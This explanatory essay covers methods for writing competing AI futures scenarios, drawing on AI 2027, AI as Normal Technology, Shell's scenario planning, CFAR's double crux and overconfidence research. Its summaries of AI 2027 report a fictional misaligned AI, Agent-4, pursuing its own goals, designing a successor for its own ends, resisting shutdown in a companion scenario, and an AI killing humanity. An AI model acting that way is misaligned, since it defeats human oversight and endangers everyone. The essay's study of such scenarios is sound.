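# Writing competing AI scenarios to find the real points of disagreement

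## Competing scenarios and cruxes: the basic ideas

Competing AI scenarios are detailed stories about the future of artificial intelligence, written so that readers can compare them. They can come from people with different views or from a single author working from different assumptions. Planners in companies, armed forces and governments have used scenarios for decades. The best-known rival accounts in AI date from April 2025, when two groups published opposing views of the coming years within two weeks of each other.

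The dispute behind competing scenarios is largely about how fast and how much AI will change the world. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarizes what many people who work on AI and its safety now expect. They think that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. They expect this loop to soon produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and the world to change radically shortly afterwards. Others expect AI to take decades to change how people live, as electricity and the internet did. The two camps can argue for a long time without finding out which beliefs separate them. People write competing scenarios in the hope of identifying those beliefs.

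### Two accounts of the coming years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month from mid-2025. OpenBrain builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help; by September 2027, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 have raised the pace about fiftyfold. The company's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers specified. A joint committee of managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own ends, and an AI system kills humanity in 2030. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us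 by 2030, and Probably Ever*, criticizes this extinction as physically unrealistic. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has no plot. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades, because many steps separate a laboratory result from a changed economy. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and then working habits, organizations and laws adjust. Each step has its own speed limit, and developers need lessons from the later steps to make progress on the earlier ones. To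 illustrate this, Steve Newman's commentary *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess after three hours of play against itself, with self-driving cars, whose developers depend on painstaking trials on real roads and took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent. They expect humans to stay in control and spend a growing share of their working time supervising AI.

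### Scenarios and forecasts

The word "scenario" has no settled definition. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) observed that researchers kept responding to the confusion by adding new definitions, and proposed building a shared one from parts of the existing ones. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on company reporting, defines a scenario in its glossary entry *Scenario* as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

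Here, a scenario is a concrete account of one way the future could unfold, with events in order. It need not be the future its author thinks most likely. A forecast is a probability attached to a stated event by a stated date, such as a 30% chance that an AI system will pass a named test by the end of next year. If someone publishes many forecasts, others can score their record. A scenario is harder to score because parts of it can come true while others don't. In the 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but judge that its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

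*AI 2027* is a borderline case. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as their best guess and give predictive accuracy as their goal, but they also call it one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note to its front page to clarify that, when they published, 2027 was their modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work), while their median dates were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 53% thinly over all the years after that. This person considers 2027 the most likely year but still thinks AGI will probably arrive after 2029. An author can therefore honestly offer a story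 set in the modal year as a best guess while expecting AGI to arrive later.

A scenario can also be a proposal. In *AI 2040*, their follow-up to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) tell a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI as Normal Technology* fits neither definition well. Narayanan and Kapoor say they aim at the "median outcome", but they attach no probabilities and put no events in sequence, so a reader who wants to compare their view with *AI 2027* must write part of the scenario.

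### Pairs, branches and opponents

Paired scenarios are two accounts built on different assumptions and meant to be compared. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is paired with the organization's earlier *AI 2027*. In the original, a single company, OpenBrain, leads the AI race, while in the new scenario two competitors are only a month behind it. The new scenario also drops the assumption that the AI Agent-4 would let its makers shut it down without resisting. Because both assumptions change at once, a reader cannot be sure which change made events turn out differently.

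A branching scenario is one account that splits at a stated event into two or more continuations. *AI 2027*, for example, follows a single story until a committee decides what to do about Agent-4, and branches on that decision.

In adversarial scenario writing, rival accounts are written by people who actually disagree, or by someone appointed to argue the other side. For example, a skeptic might answer *AI 2027* with a month-by-month story of slow adoption, perhaps for the prize money that Kokotajlo and colleagues offered for the best alternatives. The categories overlap, since two opponents can easily write a pair of scenarios.

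The point where an author splits a scenario into branches shows what that author is unsure about, which may be quite different from what an opponent disputes. The two endings of *AI 2027* split at a committee's vote in October 2027, after AI systems have taken over AI research and sped it up fiftyfold. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the story well before then, so the vote is not where the two views diverge.

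### Cruxes

The two sides are looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger matter in dispute. The term comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. In CFAR's "double crux" technique, two people look for a question that is a crux for both of them.

In CFAR's example, one person believes A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and the other disagrees. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about. B might be that uniforms weaken class divisions, because clothes no longer show whose family has money. B is a crux for the supporter if learning that B is false would be enough to make them give up A, and a crux for the opponent if learning that B is true would be enough to make them accept A. If both conditions hold, the two people agree that A is true if B is true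 and false if B is false. They still disagree about uniforms, but they now agree about what would settle the question, and B can usually be tested with evidence. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts this shared set of if-then statements as the victory, whether or not anyone goes on to settle B.

People seldom share a single, clear crux. CFAR allows for a person who has eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, and for conversations in which only one side can name a crux. The pair begin by agreeing on terms and finding specific test cases, because some disagreements disappear once both people mean the same thing. If B is as vague as A, they start again and look for a C. Sabien admits that the technique "has yet to receive formal study", so its reputation is based on the experience of the people who teach and practice it.

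Much of what people argue about is not a crux for anyone. Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will automate AI research in 2028 or in 2033. Both think the danger depends on whether developers can tell an obedient system from one that only appears obedient, and neither thinks five more years would change whether they can. Settling the date would therefore not change either person's view of the risk. CFAR describes a listener fidgeting for ten minutes while someone proves a sub-point that could never have changed the listener's mind.

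Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, apparently because the model had disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so they think neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them. A question can also be a crux for only one side. Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor said in the later exchange between the two groups that it was not one for them. Narayanan's position may be changing. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity and gives recursive self-improvement as the example, which comes close to treating it as a crux.

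### Conditional probability

Most people who disagree about AI hold their views with some degree of confidence, not as flat yes or no, and for them a crux is a matter of how far an answer would move a probability. The tool for this is conditional probability: the chance of one event on the supposition that another happens. In symbols, the probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

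Suppose Anna and Ben are planning a picnic. Both think it has a 10% chance of going ahead if it rains and a 90% chance if the day stays dry. Anna puts the chance of rain at 30%, so her overall chance for the picnic is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 66%. Ben puts rain at 80% and arrives at 26%. They are 40 points apart about the picnic but would agree once they knew the weather, so rain is a shared crux. They may also disagree about whether the bakery will have rye bread, but if the answer wouldn't change either person's estimate for the picnic, the bread isn't a crux.

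A conditional probability need not reflect cause and effect. If Anna sees her neighbors leave the house with umbrellas, she should lower the probability she gives the picnic, because the umbrellas are evidence of rain, even though they don't prevent a picnic.

A conditional question asks a forecaster, for example, how likely a catastrophe is by 2040 if AI systems automate AI research by 2030, and how likely it is if they do not. If the two answers are nearly the same, automation by 2030 is not a crux for that forecaster. It may be one if the answers are far apart and the forecaster is unsure whether automation will happen by then. Forecasters combine this uncertainty with the gap between the answers in a measure called the value of information.

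### The hope and the fears

The argument for writing scenarios is that detail exposes assumptions that general discussion leaves hidden. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often too vague to examine, and report that describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that most policy proposals for managing advanced AI are abstract enough to fit many possible futures, so nobody has worked through their tradeoffs in even one, and contradictions can go unnoticed. Larsen wants a large set of competing concrete scenarios, some predicting what will happen and others recommending what should. CFAR gives similar advice for private arguments. Someone who can't say why school uniforms are a good idea can try describing the better school that would result, and work back from that description to the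 underlying beliefs. Newman did something like this as a reader of both 2025 texts, and reduced *AI as Normal Technology* to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and the choice is that people will not take humans out of the loop.

One worry is that competing scenarios will instead entrench the camps that write them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe worldviews as tight bundles of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another. When the *AI 2027* team presses them for a concrete picture of 2035 or 2045, they reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other side's worldview. They also report that, as data come in on how fast people are taking up AI, each side seems to grow more certain of its own reading. If data can have this effect,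 a well-told scenario could easily make the division worse.

The other fear is that readers will mistake a vivid story for a likely one. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. A reader may remember the 6–4 vote but forget that the authors offered it as one possibility among many, and even the authors can omit that qualification when they summarize their work. When it introduced *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wrote, without giving a probability, that in *AI 2027* "we predicted" that the race between companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

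## Choosing the set of futures and writing them to be compared

Anyone writing competing scenarios has to decide how many futures to describe, how they should differ, and how to write them so that readers can compare them. Many AI scenario projects borrow their answers from corporate planners.

### Scenario planning at Shell

Herman Kahn, an American strategist who analyzed the likely consequences of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, often gets credit for inventing scenario planning. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) add in *Living in the Futures* that a French school around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar practice at the same time. American planners came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French wrote more about what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who built up scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, knew both traditions but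 followed neither, requiring above all that a scenario be plausible.

Shell had a computerized planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed the oil business would carry on much as before. Around 1970, Wack tried an alternative at the company's French subsidiary. It was uncertain how much natural gas would be available there to compete with oil, and whether the French government would stop favoring national oil companies. Two possible answers to each question gave a grid of four cells, with a scenario for each. Peter Schwartz, a later head of Shell's scenario team, promoted such two-by-two grids as a consultant, and people often take them for the Shell method. To use one, planners pick the two uncertainties that matter most, draw them as crossing axes, and write a story for each quarter.

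Wack (1985) reports in *Scenarios* that the French grid gave decision-makers little help. It combined uncertainties that managers already knew about, and the strategies it suggested were obvious and contradicted one another. Studying how the uncertainties affected each other was more useful because it showed that some outcomes were already settled. Wack compares this to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, people can predict that the water will reach Benares, far downstream, about a week later.

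The team at Shell's head office therefore looked at what each oil-producing country had to gain. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within the decade, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, the oil supply is interrupted in 1975. In the B family, enough oil somehow remains available, as most Shell managers expected.

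The B family was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to accept its scenarios. One scenario needed three "miracles": large new finds in every oil region, producers happy to use up their reserves for the consumer's benefit, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each region. With four such regions and independent finds, the chance of finding enough in all four would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%.

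In the following months, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centers acted on the warning. The oil shock came in the fall of 1973, earlier than in the scenarios. Shell became famous for foreseeing it, but Wilkinson and Kupers, who both once worked there and interviewed almost every surviving planner, have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. They credit the company's global scenarios only with indirect benefits, such as making leaders more comfortable with uncertainty.

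Shell's experience is more useful for deciding how many futures to write. Wack came to think that six had been far too many. By the mid-1970s Shell's planners usually wrote three, but managers were tempted to treat the middle one as a best guess, and since 1989 the norm has been two. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who work from only one scenario are more likely to anchor on it, basing all their later estimates on the first. Shell's planners also avoided pairing a good future with a bad one, because they thought people learn nothing from a perfect future and don't want to think about a terrible one. *AI 2027* does pair extinction with a hopeful ending, so a reader can easily pick the ending they would like without asking which is more likely.

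### Leaving out the probabilities

Newland and Wack published no odds with their scenarios, and most planners have followed them. Wilkinson and Kupers give a social reason, which is that a story isn't a position, so nobody in the room has to be for or against it or fall in line with the chief executive's opinion. Overlapping stories also pose a logical problem, because their probabilities would not add up to 100%. The five stories in *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), overlap in this way, and the office expects the real future to include elements of each.

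The case against leaving probabilities off scenarios is that readers supply their own. Shell's managers did so when they settled on the middle scenario. Climate researchers met the same problem with RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions that studies often called "business as usual." Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, told their colleagues to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. One worry, Scientific American reported, was that doing so could make the Paris Agreement's targets look less achievable than they are. But if every pathway carries a single best estimate, decision-makers may trust the numbers more than the evidence warrants.

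Wack was less strict than the doctrine that grew out of Shell. His team considered the A family more likely and told managers that the three miracles would not happen. In the 1973 scenarios, the team went further and made the oil disruption the baseline. It kept two "phantom" futures, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, solely to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

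The sensible compromise for rival AI scenarios is to keep percentages out of the story and state elsewhere which events the author thinks likely. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* notes that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a narrative. It recommends footnotes and supplements, so that readers can tell the parts the author is confident in from the guesses.

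### Four arrangements of AI futures

*AI 2027* uses the simplest arrangement, one story with one fork, at the committee's vote on Agent-4. The fork isolates the effect of the vote only if nothing else changes. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the hopeful ending starts from "roughly" the same premises as the first, which could allow for large differences. If they had also made Agent-4's successors a little easier to control in the hopeful ending, readers would credit the vote with improvements that came from that change.

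*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a larger set, with five scenarios that have two endings each. It presents them by whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and by whether one developer dominates or many compete. The Centre explains that its team began with 25 factors that could change important policy decisions, then kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. The team turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, the answer for "Automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity.

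This procedure, called morphological analysis, can show which developments fit together and which exclude each other. The interesting disagreements are about which combinations to leave out. The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. It also left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. The team says it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, and that the omitted combination isn't unlikely. Someone who supports open models will therefore not find the future they expect in the set, and may reasonably feel that it was not written for them.

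The forks in these scenarios also differ in kind from the one in *AI 2027*, which depends on how a committee chooses to vote. "Plateau" runs as a single story until 2027, when a company called FrontierAI stakes everything on one last enormous training run. In the first ending, "A bright winter," the new system is only modestly better, investors pull out, and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the second, "Decentralised mayhem," the training run succeeds, another company releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. This fork depends on how much the training run improves the system, which is a fact about the technology that evidence could settle. With the fork in *AI 2027*, two people could agree completely about the consequences of the vote and still disagree about how the committee would vote.

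"Plateau" does not isolate its fact very well, though. The disaster in the second ending also requires a company to release the model, a research group to break its safeguards, and governments to ignore the warnings. The breakthrough is also hard to reconcile with the scenario's stated assumption that reliable autonomous systems remain out of reach.

The two futures in AI Pathways, a project of the nonprofit Foresight Institute, are separate from the start. In one, developers concentrate on "Tool AI," powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to act alone. In the other, progress follows "d/acc," short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which many groups build technologies that protect people and help them coordinate. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both reports from expert interviews and several rounds of comments. The institute linked the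 reports to public forecasting questions and offered a small prize for good comments. It presents the two futures as plausible under certain conditions, not as predictions, and chose them because people often mention them but seldom describe them in detail.

Like the two-company companion to *AI 2027*, this pair changes too much at once to show which change caused the different outcomes. The two futures could also coexist, since a decentralized world might run largely on tool-like systems. The pair is more useful for showing what people want and what each hopeful future depends on. The Tool AI future depends on the claim that limited systems could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. That claim is more likely to be a crux than anything in the plot.

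In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend one path, Plan A, and compare it with four alternatives. The alternatives, labeled B, C, D and S, stand for the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence or fail to respond. They recommend Plan A's policies but present the consequences as predictions, so a critic can accept the predictions and still not want the outcome, or the reverse. Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as a "floor" for judging other proposals, meaning that anyone with a rival plan should be able to say where it leads and whether that is at least as good.

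Writers may not always be able to vary one thing at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that someone who mixes pieces of their view with pieces of *AI 2027* risks an inconsistent muddle, and that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. If they are right about this, the two sides need two full accounts instead of one story that branches. Two accounts show that the views differ but not where, so the writers then have to go back through both and ask which differences would remain if they changed one assumption and kept the rest.

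### Writing a story forwards

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* chronologically. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, and then scrapped it and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. Working forwards helps with this because each period has to follow from the one before, while an author who starts from a conclusion can always find events that lead to it. A second draft also helps, because by then the authors know what their early assumptions lead to and can decide whether they still believe them.

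More than a hundred people commented on the drafts, and the authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In these role-playing games, people play companies, governments and other actors and decide what to do as events unfold. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, a session takes four hours and 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI system that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end in superintelligence, but the AI obeys its makers in only some of them. Governments sometimes don't notice what is happening, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe a comparable strategy game called Intelligence Rising.

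The exercises are good at producing moves that one author would not have thought of, since each player looks after the interests of a single role. They cannot test the premises, because the players begin after the most disputed events have taken place. Most games reach superintelligence, which is to be expected when they start with a superhuman programmer and an arms race. A skeptic would learn more from a game that opened in an ordinary hospital or bank, with players as managers, regulators and staff.

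The AI Futures Project chose April 2027 as the opening date because it was the last point in the story that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, major governments would start to consider extreme moves. Yet the published scenario does not fork until the committee's vote in October, so readers follow a single storyline through six months in which the project's own exercises took many different courses.

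A rival to *AI 2027* also has to compete with the quality of its writing. Four forecasters worked out the content, and Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote it to be engaging. If only one of the two accounts has a writer like that, readers will partly be comparing writers. The simplest remedy is to have the same editor revise both accounts to the same length.

### Testing a policy with a scenario

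The AI Futures Project has also proposed using detailed stories to test policies, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The test is to write a plausible scenario in which the proposed policy makes the world better. Scenario planners explore a range of futures and prepare for several of them, whereas scenario scrutiny checks a single plan. It relies mainly on asking "what happens next?" and then asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Wack's team had asked much the same thing about Iran and Saudi Arabia.

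Many slogans fail the first question. "Beat China in the AGI race" leaves open what the winner should do with a one-year lead. A proposal to retrain workers whose jobs AI takes over may assume that they will move into new kinds of work, as people did in earlier waves of automation. Its author would have to explain where workers go if AI can do the new jobs too. Treaties that work only if governments stop looking for ways out of them fail the second question.

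The project's best evidence is a mistake the team found while drafting *AI 2040*. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI system that could outperform human programmers, but realized that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it. The team says this also changed which policies it now prioritizes.

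Whether a policy seems to work can depend on whose scenario the critic uses. The AI Futures Project tests a law that would make AI companies liable for harm by adding it to *AI 2027* at the point where OpenBrain must decide what to do about Agent-4. The law makes no difference there. The project concedes that someone who mainly fears criminal misuse of AI would pick another scenario, in which courts still function and the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful. The disagreement about liability then becomes a disagreement about which future is more likely.

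The equilibrium question is also a weaker test than it looks. One reader commented that it assumes rational governments, an assumption that fails when leaders act on ego or whim. *AI 2040* also exempts America from the test. As *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario, America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, including by obstructing America when that benefits them. This is defensible in a recommendation, but it leaves the most important actor's choices untested. For example, a commenter on Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement of *AI 2040* asked why an American government facing angry voters and very powerful AI companies would not simply take over the companies, a possibility the commenter said the scenario never considers.

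The AI Futures Project compares scenario scrutiny to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm. A blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but not having one is a bad sign. The project also warns that writing in detail can make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. Few people volunteer for this scrutiny. *AI 2040* observes that it may embarrass an author's favorite policy, and that applying it to a rival's policy takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. An exchange between opponents changes those incentives by giving each side a reason to look for gaps in the other's scenario.

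### Rules for accounts that readers can compare

A few working rules make two scenarios much easier to compare. No controlled trial has tested these rules, so the reasons for them come mostly from flaws in published scenarios.

Both accounts should begin from the same written description of the present. Otherwise the authors may mistake a disagreement about last year for one about 2030. The two 2025 camps, for instance, already differ about how fast AI is spreading. If two authors can't agree on the description, they should list the disputed facts and find out what would settle them, because they may already have found a crux.

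People writing competing scenarios should write entries for the same dates. The endings of "Plateau" don't do this. "A bright winter" covers mid-2027 to early 2029 in one entry, while "Decentralised mayhem" divides mid-2027 to mid-2029 into five. A reader who wants to know how the two worlds differ in March 2028 has to guess what "A bright winter" looks like that month.

Each entry should report on the same things, even when nothing has changed. "A bright winter" covers energy use and doctors' use of AI for diagnosis, while "Decentralised mayhem" mentions neither and concentrates on cybercrime. Doctors may have carried on as before in the second world, or the authors may not have thought about them. *AI 2027* shows one way to do better, with statistics that change as the reader scrolls through the story, as Kokotajlo described on a Lawfare podcast. A rival author could fill in the same display.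 Four or five measures are probably enough, and each side should choose some of them, or the display will cover only what one side considers important.

Authors should mark every branch point and say whether it depends on a fact, a choice or an accident. This includes places where the story could easily have gone another way but the author saw no need for a second ending. An opponent can then object to a particular line and say what they would put there instead.

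Each side should confirm that the other has stated its view fairly. The strictest check is the economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test," named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. A person passes by stating an opposing view so well that people who hold it can't tell the statement from one of their own. In a scenario exercise, each side could write one entry of the other's future, mix it with entries the other side wrote, and ask the other side's allies to pick out the imitation. A lighter version is to let opponents strike out any sentence that misdescribes their view.

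The exchange that followed the two 2025 texts shows why a check is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to perfect human brains for forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor define human ability as what people can do with training and tools, including AI tools, so the reply did not address their claim. They read the reply several times and still couldn't tell where they and Alexander disagreed. They don't suspect bad faith, and they say that moderated conversations, of which they joined eight to ten within about a year, have worked better. Participants feel free to ask stupid questions because someone edits the recording before publication.

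In the joint article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025), each of the two camps describes its own expectations. That prevents misstatement, but it doesn't show that either group could have described the other's expectations. Shell's three-miracles scenario would have failed the check because Wack's team wrote it to discredit what managers believed. An author who expects fast change can easily write a gradual future with the same aim.

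### The future without a plot

Even a fair-minded author will find a gradual future harder to write than a fast one, because hospitals renegotiating software contracts and regulators extending a consultation are less dramatic than a race, a secret and a deadline. The "Plateau" endings have this problem too, with only one entry for the calm world and five for the chaotic one.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write such scenarios, though they did expect the world of 2027 to be pretty much like that of 2025. They go no further for three reasons, which follow from their theory. First, they think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects, which emerge from the way people and technology interact. For example, AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not arrive. Second, they believe people and institutions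 can still choose among very different futures, so they regard their framework as partly a recommendation. Third, they see little point in looking beyond the world they describe. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity.

This objection to dated scenarios is serious, but it doesn't rule out all of them. An author can write "we don't know" in an entry, or give a range, and still say what would count as a surprise. Narayanan and Kapoor are already specific about the obstacles they expect. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernize it have become obvious. A gradual scenario could tell the story of one such institution year by year, recording who tried to change it, what stopped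 them and which obstacles were eventually overcome.

If the skeptics don't write this scenario, someone else will and may get it wrong. For example, pairing *AI 2027* with "A bright winter" would not test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, even though the two scenarios look like an obvious pair. Change is gradual in "A bright winter" mainly because the technology stalls, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on a stall. The story has progress leveling off by late 2026, which did not happen, but that failed forecast doesn't count against them.

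Scenarios of a fast future can describe a world that is easier to understand and relate to than the real one will be. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* places the scenario it reviews halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and the reviewer expects it to make this mistake, as most science fiction does.

### A matched pair of entries

In an invented example that follows the rules, two authors agree on the state of the world in January 2027. At the leading AI developer, research moves twice as fast as it would without AI. The ten largest American home insurers use AI to draft claim decisions, and a person signs each one. The authors also agree to report on the pace of research, the insurers, how closely people check the AI agents' work, and what Congress has done.

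*Fast account, December 2028.* Research at the leading developer moves eight times as fast as it would without AI. The agents have chosen their own experiments since March, and they choose so well that the shortage of chips hardly slows them. Four of the ten insurers now settle claims without a human signature after a judge in Ohio accepted the practice in September. Staff at the developer read one agent report in fifty. Congress has held hearings but passed no legislation.

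*Gradual account, December 2028.* Research at the leading developer moves three times as fast as it would without AI. The agents have chosen their own experiments since March, but the experiments have to wait for chips, and the pace has barely changed since the spring. A person still signs every claim at all ten insurers, because the judge in Ohio ruled in September that a licensed adjuster must answer for each decision. Staff at the developer read one in five agent reports. Congress has held hearings but passed no legislation.

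The authors agree about more than they might have expected. Both think that agents will be choosing experiments by March 2028, and neither expects anything from Congress. The difference in how many reports people read probably follows from the pace of research, since faster research produces more reports. The two remaining branch points are whether better-chosen experiments can make up for a shortage of chips, which is a factual question, and what a judge decides.

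The court case doesn't depend on chips, so the authors can separate the two by adding a third entry, in which research moves eight times as fast and the judge still insists on a human signature. Each author then writes what happens to the insurers by 2032. The gradual author might say that little changes, because the obstacle is a law and better AI can't remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument, that improving AI's technical design cannot overcome the outside limits on building and deploying it. The fast author might say that AI-run competitors with far lower costs have pushed the old insurers out of business or got the law changed. If those are their answers, their main disagreement is about whether very fast research eventually wears down obstacles outside the laboratory, rather than about the chips or the judge. Neither of the original entries mentioned that question.

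## Does considering several futures correct overconfidence?

One reason to write a second scenario is that it may make the author less sure of the first. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since at least 1980, first using quiz questions and later studying management students and transport planners.

The experiments measure three outcomes. Some measure the width of the ranges people give, such as a planner's estimate that oil will almost certainly cost between $60 and $90 a barrel next year. Others measure calibration, meaning whether the things a person gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A few measure the decisions people make. Improving one outcome doesn't necessarily improve the others. Widening a planner's 90% ranges would improve calibration if they contained the true price only half the time, but worsen it if they already contained it 90% of the time. In either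 case, the planner's company might still buy the same amount of oil.

### Reasons against one's own answer

For *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff recruited 73 volunteers through the University of Oregon's student newspaper. They answered two-option quiz questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions that counted, the volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They did the same for another ten, but only after filling in a table with every reason they could find for and against each option.

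Without the table, the volunteers were right 62.9% of the time but gave their answers an average probability of 72.0%, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the table, they were right 66.9% of the time and their average probability was 69.7%, so the gap shrank to 2.8 points. Koriat and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the probability given to each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The volunteers scored 0.246 without the table, hardly better than that, and 0.209 with it.

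A second experiment, with 200 people, ruled out practice as the explanation and tested which kinds of reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, each person wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration. Writing a reason for it had no effect, presumably because people think of those reasons anyway, and writing one of each produced no statistically significant improvement.

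The difference between writing only a reason against and writing one of each is less clear than this suggests. The measure of miscalibration fell by 0.006 in both groups, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the group that wrote just a reason against. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, did not improve, which somewhat supports the idea that balanced lists don't work.

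Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote one reason for their answer and one against it, the reason against often just qualified the reason for. Of the 66 people who had to argue only against their own answers, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favor. In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer was related to how strong they thought the reasons for it were (a correlation of 0.66 for the first reason listed), but not to the strength of the reasons against it (−0.02). People can evidently write down a good counterargument and then ignore it. *Known Unknowns* (2015) suggests the Iraq war as a possible real-world case, in which observers gave too much weight to evidence that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction.

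Telling people to be fair seems to reduce bias less than giving them the opposite view to think about. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested both approaches in two experiments with 150 participants. One experiment looked at how people judge new evidence on social issues, which they tend to read as support for what they already believe, and the other at how they check their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible, whether the researchers asked for it directly or used materials that brought the opposite to mind. This makes sense, since people who think they are already being fair won't do anything differently when told to be fair.

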